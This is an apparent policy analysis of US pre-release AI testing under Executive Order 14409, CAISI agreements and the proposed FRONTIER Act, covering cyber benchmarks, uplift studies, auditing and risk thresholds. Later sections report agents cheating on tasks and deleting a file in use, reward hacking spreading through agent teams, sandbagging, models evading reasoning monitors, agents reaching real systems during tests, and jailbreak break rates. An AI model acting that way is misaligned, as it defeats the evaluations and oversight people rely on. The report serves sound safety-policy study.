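Developers have two voluntary ways to show the federal government a model before they release it. The older is an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which looks at national security risks in general. The newer is a framework for models with advanced hacking ability, under section 3 of Executive Order 14409. Officials finished the framework by August 2026 but have not published it, so most of what the public knows comes from people who attended private briefings.

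### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defense) 60 days to set up the process. They first had to create a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack, and choose the level of hacking ability at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

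The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The White House's text is a little loose here, because the words "such a determination" follow a phrase about setting the threshold, not about whether a particular model has crossed it. The sensible reading is that the director decides both.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and use. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, before attackers have the same tool.

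The last clause disclaims mandatory licensing. Under the order alone, a developer could refuse to submit a model, offer ten days instead of 30, or release the model even if the review went badly. The government would need another legal power to stop the developer, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

### When the 30 days end

In the order, the 30-day period of government access comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service correctly states. Many other descriptions get this wrong. For example, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) describes the 30 days as a period before public release.

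If the government gets a model 30 days before a developer's trusted partners do, and the partners get it three weeks before general sale, the government has access 51 days before the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. Nor does it make the government's access exclusive, although Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes it as exclusive. The developer's own staff and private evaluators could keep working on the model unless the framework prevents it.

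An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ninety days would give testers far more time to find abilities that appear only after sustained effort. But a developer that releases a major model every three months would almost always have one under review, and a competitor might release something better before the review ended. Thirty days is easier for companies to accept, though the Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to identify the risks. The case for a longer review is strongest when a model is much more capable than its predecessor.

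### What people know about the framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with a larger group that, Forlini reports, included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the invited companies agreed to the arrangement, although one source said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

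Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents and relies on several people briefed on the meetings. The table combines it with Nolan's reporting.

| Subject | What sources say the framework contains | No public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | What those phrases mean, and how they fit with the classified hacking threshold |
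| Version to submit | One as close to release as possible | Whether a late change to the model restarts the review |
| Security | Storage in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses the model | Whether the developer or the government runs those environments |
| Staff access | Limits on employees' access during the 30 days | Which employees, and how strict the limits are |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who decides if they disagree |
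| Open models | Excluded, with no restriction on them after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |

The reported definition does not match the order very well. The order's only test is hacking ability, while the framework's criteria seem to be whether a model is closed, whether it is state-of-the-art and whether it threatens national security. A closed model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might meet the reported definition and fail the order's test. An open model that was excellent at hacking might pass the order's test but fall outside the reported definition. The full text may resolve this, but companies that have not seen it cannot know.

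Nolan thinks the limits on employees seem to apply to the developer's own staff, which would make the framework one of the few federal policies to restrict internal use. If a company submitted a new model every 60 days, its researchers could lose normal access to their best model for half the year. The limits can't be absolute, because the company's engineers would need access to fix any problems the reviewers found.

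A framework for early access should also cover who gets it, but little is publicly known about the trusted partners. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that roughly 100 organizations have access and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can qualify. When reporters asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

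### Open models

Excluding open models is the strangest of the reported choices, because review before release is more valuable for them than for closed models. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model or switch it off after release, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which are very unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, says that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models and that restricting their use is a separate dispute over access and procurement. Officials can also test a Chinese model once its weights are public. But neither reason applies well to an American company about to publish the weights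 of a dangerous model, because the company could cooperate and testing after release would be too late.

People disagree about whether the exclusion helps open developers commercially. It spares them a month of review, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". But Nolan reports that some open-model companies worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. That preference would be odd, since a review for hacking ability singles out the models most dangerous in the wrong hands.

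### Refusals to publish

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official accepted that distinction but told Axios the administration was not going to "broadcast" unclassified things "to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

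On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, having received no documents. It wants the text of the framework, the terms and names of the participants, and the criteria for giving organizations access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. Eight days after the lawsuit, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They accept that officials may need to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026).

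The government responded quickly to the lawsuit but disclosed little. The White House science office released 132 pages, but almost everything of interest was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office still declined in early November to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

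### The testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements provided for joint research as well as access to models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

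On 5 May 2026, less than a month before Trump signed the order, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary chatbot may simply refuse to help with an attack, so these versions let testers see what help someone could get by stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

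The public now receives less information from this work. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation in May, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, released a letter asking the White House about the reported order (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a California Democrat in the House, asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked reports and the missing documents by 1 September. Gizmodo reports that CAISI was still expected to evaluate models and share its findings inside the government.

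The two routes now overlap, although they differ in several ways:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Five companies with announced agreements | Companies that officials have briefed and that choose to join |
| Subject | National security risks generally | Hacking ability in the order; national security risks in the reported text |
| What the testers get | Models before and after release, often without full safeguards | A nearly finished model, in a secure environment |
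| Time limit | None announced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Help for outside defenders | None required | Early access for trusted partners |
| What the public gets | No assessments since the June order to stop, as far as is known | Nothing so far |

### A release calendar for 2027

A hypothetical developer has an agreement with CAISI and also joins the framework. It has nearly finished a closed model with strong hacking capabilities and wants to give trusted partners access three weeks before the public release.

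| Date | Under the order | With CAISI | Possible delay or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether the model is likely to be covered | Testers get an early version without safeguards | The developer cannot check the answer, because the threshold is classified |
| 1 February | Officials get a nearly finished model and run the benchmark | Testers get the same version | The 30 days may start now or only at designation |
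| 8 February | The NSA director designates the model | Testing continues | The developer may disagree, with no published way to appeal |
| 22 February | The review continues | Testers find a way around the safeguards | The developer has to decide whether to change the model |
| 3 March | Thirty days are up, and trusted partners get access | Testing can continue | The two sides may disagree about who the partners should be |
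| 24 March | Public release | Testing can continue after release | Officials may ask for more time |

The first disagreement could be about when the 30 days started. The order offers 30 days of access to "covered frontier models", and this model did not become one until 8 February. If the period started then, the partners would get the model on 10 March and the public on 31 March. The developer would reply that it started on 1 February, when officials began using the model. De Mooy found that the staged release of GPT-5.6 over the summer left undefined when the period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it expires.

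Fixing the weakness could add to the delay. If the developer retrains the model by 25 February and the changed version needs a fresh 30 days, the partners would wait until 27 March and the public until 17 April. Requiring a fresh 30 days would give the developer a reason to leave the weakness unfixed until after release. Retesting only what the change could plausibly have affected would be better. Under a 90-day window starting on 1 February, the partners would have waited until 2 May and the public until 23 May, even without any retraining.

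A developer that used only the CAISI route would face none of these waits, since NIST has announced no minimum period between testing and release. It could release a model the day after handing it over, before the testers had learned much.

The early-access exception in SB 53, a state law, covers only development and evaluation. A bank that uses the new model to search its own software for security holes is not mainly evaluating the model. The developer may therefore have to publish its transparency report on 3 March, when the partners get access, rather than on 24 March. Redactions could hide details, but the report would still reveal that the model exists. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by allowing confidential deployments.

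### Arguments for secrecy and cooperation

The administration has said little publicly to defend keeping the benchmark secret, but the case for doing so is strong. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tests which attacks worry the NSA most. Some test problems may also involve real flaws that nobody has patched yet.

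An informal process is also quick, which matters because models' hacking ability improved so fast in 2026. The agencies had a framework 60 days after Trump signed the order, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days after enactment just to write several of its rules. Officials can change a private framework in an afternoon if a new kind of model makes it obsolete.

Companies may also share more with officials they trust. A model without safeguards is one of the most sensitive things a developer has, yet developers gave CAISI many of them though no law required it. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, while officials were still writing the framework. Under a mandatory system, lawyers might advise companies to share only what the law requires.

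These are good reasons to protect tests and trade secrets, but not to keep the rules of the process secret. De Mooy notes that the US government has for decades published the technical thresholds in its export controls on encryption and computing hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI before the administration stopped it from publishing assessments, so the prospect of some publication evidently did not deter them.

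### Arguments against

A developer that was not at the briefing cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, and may not volunteer for a process it has never seen. Semafor reports that this worries people in the industry. Customers have a similar problem. In a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), a representative of Legion, a business that builds with frontier models, says its decisions depend on whether a model has been reviewed and whether the government might suspend it at short notice. Independent evaluators do not know whether federal testers check for the kind of escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so they may duplicate the government's work or skip tests they wrongly think it has run.

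The unequal treatment is harder to defend than the inconvenience. A bank on the partner list can patch its systems weeks before a rival that is not. Some companies must get access first if defenders are to have a head start, but without published criteria, an excluded company cannot tell whether officials judged it a security risk, overlooked it or favored a competitor. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories also warn that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

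The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses access, so officials might first see a dangerous model when everyone else does. Some critics have nearly the opposite complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …*, uses similar language. Both complaints can be right. After the export controls in June, a company with large federal contracts or an upcoming share sale may feel that it has no real choice. A company with less to lose can still refuse, and its model may be the one that most needs testing.

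Only Congress can close that gap reliably, by requiring access to the most capable models. The administration could deal with most of the other objections now by publishing the procedure and keeping the tests secret. De Mooy suggests a fixed maximum period, release by default when it ends, written reasons for any restriction, a way to appeal, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and with what results. Developers in a voluntary process can already release a model on day 31, though making release the default would worry people who think 30 days is too short. A published rule would at least force officials who want to stop a release to name the law that lets them.

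## Choosing the evaluation criteria

Before a developer can use a test score to decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or restrict its own staff's access, somebody has to choose which abilities matter and how much ability is too much. No American law sets a passing score. The state laws leave the thresholds to each developer's safety framework, and Executive Order 14409 leaves its threshold to the director of the NSA. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would add an outside judgment about whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

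### From a harm to a decision

Evaluators start by naming a harm, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, and then work out how it could happen. An attacker would need to find a flaw in widely used software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), move through the victims' networks and do the damage. Evaluators can then design tasks based on each stage. To test exploit writing, they can give the model a known flaw and see how far it gets. For the later stages, they can build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and have the model attack it.

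The next step is elicitation, the attempt to draw out everything the model can do. Testers switch off safeguards, supply good tools and instructions, and allow plenty of time. They should also allow repeated attempts, because a real attacker would try more than once. If a model completes a simulated attack in 30 percent of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A 50 percent threshold means little until someone decides whether it applies to the success rate for one attempt or for ten.

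Evaluators also need a baseline, such as an earlier model or a skilled person with ordinary tools, to see what the new model adds. The threshold is the result at which the developer must act, and it is best to set it before anyone sees the scores. Finally, testers turn the safeguards back on and try to get past them. Good safeguards may make a capable model safe enough to release, but they don't reduce the need to protect its weights.

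The same steps work for other dangers, though the tasks get less realistic. The thresholds here are invented.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A model breaks into many networks | A model helps a novice make a pathogen | A model evades its monitors and copies itself elsewhere | AI improves faster than safety staff can test it |
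| Tasks | Exploit writing, cyber ranges | Expert questions, laboratory trials with harmless organisms | Simulated escapes, attempts to hide actions | Research projects, company data on progress |
| Baseline | Skilled hackers with existing tools | Novices with internet access | Earlier models under the same monitoring | Pace of research before heavy AI use |
| Possible threshold | Takes over a defended network in 1 of 10 attempts | Doubles novices' success rate | Evades monitors in 1 of 100 attempts | Doubles the pace of progress |
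| Safeguards to judge | Refusals, account checks, early patching | Refusals, filters, screening of DNA orders | Monitoring, isolation, limited permissions | Human approval, limits on computing power |

For biological weapons, the most informative evaluation is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for such studies and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. It notes that models already beat PhD-level experts on some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) related to biological and chemical misuse. But these benchmarks test question answering, which is easier than laboratory work.

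Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with only the internet, and another 100 attempt it with both the internet and the model. Four succeed without the model and nine with it. The success rate more than doubles, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference or an alarming one.

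Evaluators don't agree on what to measure for loss of control and automated research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses escape scenarios to test whether models replicate themselves. It treats uncontrolled AI research mainly as the risk that agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. METR measured a different danger at Anthropic, that of faster research, and a developer could pass a test for one danger while failing a test for the other.

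### Which dangers each instrument covers

| Instrument | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | If the model attacks without meaningful human oversight | Expert-level help | Yes | Not by itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, including help with a cyber weapon | Help that is not publicly available | Yes | Not by itself |
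| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No | No | No |
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Yes | Not a stated focus | Not a stated focus |

The state laws and the bill cover these dangers only where they amount to catastrophic risk, and faster research alone does not meet that standard. For the CAISI agreements, the table follows *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, which lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of the tests. The White House accord concerns internal controls and audits rather than particular tests, and the SAFE AI Act has no bill text yet.

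The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) finds the executive order's focus on hacking understandable, but a test of hacking will miss other dangers. Automated AI research is the most obvious gap across all the instruments, though a company can cover it voluntarily, as Anthropic has.

### Two evaluations of hacking ability

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of a government evaluation. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and compared it with leading American models. One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability.

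CAISI used two main hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives the flawed program and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. CTF-Archive has 285 "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must break into a practice system.

| Model | ExploitBench: share of possible points | CTF-Archive: share of problems solved |
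|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The choice of benchmark affects which models a threshold covers. A 50 percent threshold on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview, while the same threshold on CTF-Archive would also cover GPT-5.5. Combining these results with those from older benchmarks, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older.

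The safeguard results also depended on the type of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during 10 tasks in which CAISI had it write exploits over many steps. A regulator who saw only the refusals would have thought the safeguards were much better than they were. CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easy misuse would be, because users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

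CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a benchmark of sensitive biological questions, and the model answered them more often than the American models did. The benchmark measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is right. The result is therefore evidence about safeguards, but only weak evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Even at the low end of its interval, Mythos Preview shows a clear gain in exploiting flaws.

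The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Benchmarks could no longer separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted serious flaws in software from 21 organizations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May, just after the selected organizations got Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running it.

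Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms overall and better judgments about which flaws are serious. That could still save defenders a lot of work. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one finds.

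### Cheating, teamwork and safeguards

Capability tests don't show what a model will do on its own initiative during a task. The security startup Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

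OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A score for exploit writing would not reveal these differences. Small gaps between models mean little, however, because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

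Even a low rate of cheating can matter for a widely used model. An agent that cheated in 0.8 percent of 100,000 daily tasks would cheat 800 times a day. The true number would depend on how often real tasks offer a chance to cheat. The kind of cheating would also matter, since faking a test result is much less serious than switching off a monitor.

Yet the state laws and the FRONTIER Act require a framework to include thresholds only for capabilities. A developer could meet that requirement without setting any threshold for how often its models cheat or deceive people.

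Testing one agent at a time can also miss how agents behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, so they should also test them in teams.

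Safeguard scores need similar care because attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get GPT-6.2 Astra to help with biological weapons has a 2.9 percent chance of breaking its safeguards. Someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. They aren't, because attackers learn from failure and developers can ban them. Competitions capture some of this because human attackers adapt to defenses, unlike a fixed list of attacks. For that reason, CAISI has worked with Gray Swan, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several developers to analyze one. In a later competition that Gray Swan ran in November, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4 percent for the least.

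### Why a good score may be wrong

**Weak elicitation.** CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when testers left out the developer's recommended prompt. Testers can easily get a prompt wrong, and a determined attacker may also have better tools than they do. CAISI tried to measure the American models' full hacking ability by switching off their external safeguards, but it left in place the refusals trained into the models, so the scores may still be a little low.

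**Models that recognize tests.** A model that can tell it is being tested might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe such behavior as a major practical challenge to safety testing. A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test and do unintended damage. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents reached real systems during a UK AISI test, and that the institute did not know afterward how far one of them had believed the scenario was fictional.

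Reading a model's written reasoning can help evaluators, but not reliably. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra and related models could evade the monitors that check this reasoning, though mostly when testers told them to try. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to break safety and security restrictions. If an evaluation depends on a monitor, the developer should publish how well the monitor performed when a model was trying to fool it.

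**Cheating on the test.** An agent may find the answer online instead of solving the problem, which inflates its score. NIST reports that CAISI searches transcripts for cheating and has people confirm the cases it finds, but may still miss some. UK AISI uses another AI model to check every step, and treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because it may also miss cases. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure the intended skill, but an agent that broke out of its test environment to get the answer has demonstrated a different dangerous ability.

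A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation can occur at scores well below 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates that only about 65 percent of the problems in one exploit benchmark are solvable as intended, so a raw score of 60 percent would be about 92 percent of the achievable maximum.

Developers may also train, deliberately or not, on public test questions. CAISI chose its benchmarks for evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, before seeing any results. On some tests that DeepSeek's own report did not cover, including one CAISI had kept private, the model did worse than readers of that report would have expected.

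**Changes after testing.** Some of the first published scores for Mythos Preview came from an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released in April was much better. Anyone who approved the release based on tests of the early version would have approved a different model from the one they tested. Better tools can also make a model more capable than it was when tested, without any change to its weights.

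Thresholds also go out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, ability grows almost sixfold in a year, the longest a developer can wait between reviews of its framework. A cautious developer would set its threshold well below the dangerous level to leave room for growth and measurement error.

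NIST has published voluntary guidance on two of these problems. AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results, and AI 800-4 reviews how organizations monitor AI after release and the difficulties they face. Stating the statistical model is useful because it shows what a margin of error covers. CAISI gives Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score as 57.2, plus or minus 1.1. That margin probably covers only variation between runs on the same 41 flaws. If scores differed from flaw to flaw by a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin for flaws of this kind in general would be 25/√41, or about 3.9 points. Mythos Preview would still be clearly ahead, but a model two points below a threshold could easily belong above it.

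### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard

The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to judge whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each.

In symbols, a model with benefits B and a probability p of causing a loss L is acceptable if B is greater than p × L. The break-even probability is B/L. For a model with $20 billion in expected benefits that could cause a $1 trillion loss, that is 20/1,000, or 2 percent.

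| Estimated probability of the loss | Expected loss | Benefits minus expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $19 billion | Acceptable |
| 2% | $20 billion | Zero | Just fails, since benefits must outweigh risk |
| 5% | $50 billion | −$30 billion | Not acceptable |

Two careful assessors could easily end up on opposite sides of the 2 percent threshold. Suppose one estimates that 20 groups would like to cause such a disaster, and that each has a 10 percent chance of trying with this model, then a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, then a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The overall probability is then about 1 percent. Halving all three percentages would lower it to about 0.13 percent, and doubling them would raise it to 8 percent. No evaluation available today can measure these percentages to within a factor of two.

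The bill also doesn't specify how to handle this uncertainty. If an assessor is 90 percent confident that the right figure is 0.1 percent and gives the remaining 10 percent to 5 percent, the average estimate is 0.59 percent, and the model passes. But the mitigation has to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, and a strict assessor could argue that it doesn't when there is a one-in-ten chance of a clear failure.

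Despite this, the standard has advantages. Every capable model carries some risk, and under a rule that left out benefits, a tiny chance of disaster could be enough to block a model that would speed up the search for new medicines. The standard also makes assessors state how likely they think a disaster is and how bad it would be. Other people can then dispute these estimates, which is harder to do with a phrase like "appropriate safeguards".

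The standard's omissions are bigger problems. It doesn't specify what to compare the benefits with. If customers could get $18 billion of the $20 billion from an older and safer model, the new one adds only $2 billion, and the break-even probability falls to 0.2 percent. The standard also doesn't specify a time period. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent adds up to about 2.5 percent over five years, so an assessor who counted five years of benefits but one year of risk would greatly understate the risk relative to the benefits.

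It also counts only catastrophic risk. A model that produced $20 billion in benefits but caused $30 billion in losses through many small frauds could pass. The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk. The developer and its customers might get most of the $20 billion, while people who never used the model would bear much of a $1 trillion loss.

Most importantly, a developer can pass without taking cheap precautions. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the model in the table passes with $19 billion to spare. If another $50 million of safeguards cut the probability to 0.01 percent, the expected loss would fall by $900 million. The developer ought to buy them, but the standard doesn't require it to. A model with $200 billion in benefits could also pass with almost a 20 percent chance of causing the disaster, which few people would accept.

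The Under Secretary could fix part of this through the minimum requirements for assessments that the bill calls for. These requirements could specify the comparison and the time period, and require a range of estimates instead of a single figure. Congress should add to the definition itself a duty to adopt safeguards that cost much less than the harm they prevent, and a maximum probability of disaster that applies however large the benefits are.

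### Fixed limits and added risk

A fixed capability limit ties a test result to a required action. For instance, a developer might have to withhold a model that can take over a defended network on its own. Developers know in advance what they have to do, and an official can enforce the rule without estimating the chance of a disaster. But the limit stays the same even if defenders patch the relevant flaws or criminals already have an equally good tool, and in those cases withholding one model may achieve little.

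An added-risk test compares the harm people could do with the model to the harm they could do without it. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and information doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

These two clauses are hard to reconcile. If a free open-weight model already gives the same help with a weapon, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available, but the clause on information suggests that other models shouldn't count toward the baseline. The difference could soon matter a great deal. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a view among the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies that governments can no longer confine powerful AI hacking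 abilities to well-meaning users.

If the baseline includes other models, an added-risk test can let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose the limit is a 5-point rise in novices' success rate on a dangerous task, and each new model adds 3 points to what the last one made possible. Every release passes, but after five releases the success rate has risen by 15 points. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, would prevent this, but a developer might then have to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to what people can do with models anyone can already download.

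It is probably best to use both fixed limits and added risk. Fixed limits suit abilities that could kill very large numbers of people, because a mistaken release would do so much harm. Added risk makes more sense for hacking, where defenders gain from the same abilities and the baseline changes every few months. Even for hacking, an official should record the total change since a fixed date, so that a series of small changes doesn't go unnoticed.

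### Public and classified criteria

Classifying the tests under Executive Order 14409 makes them harder to game and reduces the contamination that makes public benchmarks unreliable. But it also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official, the director of the NSA, both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Any of the problems with elicitation or saturation could affect the classified tests, and few people would be able to notice.

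Classification also makes it hard for developers to challenge a designation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, or to prepare for one. If developers knew roughly which abilities worried the government, they could test for them months earlier and build safeguards during training.

The government can publish a threshold without revealing the test. For example, it could announce that a model is covered if it completes a full attack on a defended corporate network in at least one of ten attempts, and keep the network secret. Gray Swan already publishes its results and methods while keeping its test items private, and CAISI describes its private benchmarks without releasing the questions. Developers would find it hard to reliably keep a model's score just below the published threshold on tests they have never seen.

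Some criteria may still need to stay secret, for example if the threshold depends on a weakness in a particular military system. In those cases, an outside body with security clearance could check the tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with the agencies involved and don't depend on AI developers for money. It accepts that an extra reviewer would take time. Because access to each model lasts only 30 days, the reviewer should check the benchmark and threshold before a model arrives, so that a dispute about the method doesn't use up testing time.

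## Choosing and overseeing outside auditors

People use the word "audit" for three jobs. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the framework and the controls supporting it are good enough. In an evaluation, the outsider tests a model.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that testers will spend 100 hours trying to break a model's safeguards before release. A compliance auditor reads the time records, finds 104 hours and reports that the developer kept its promise. An adequacy assessor concludes that 100 hours is too few because real attackers will spend thousands. An evaluator attacks the model and breaks the safeguards in six hours. All three can be right, and a developer that publicized only the compliance audit would badly mislead customers about how safe the model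 is.

No frontier AI law now in force requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires a third-party audit, as DLA Piper notes, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require compliance audits of large developers and adequacy assessments of very large ones.

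### The White House accord and its dates

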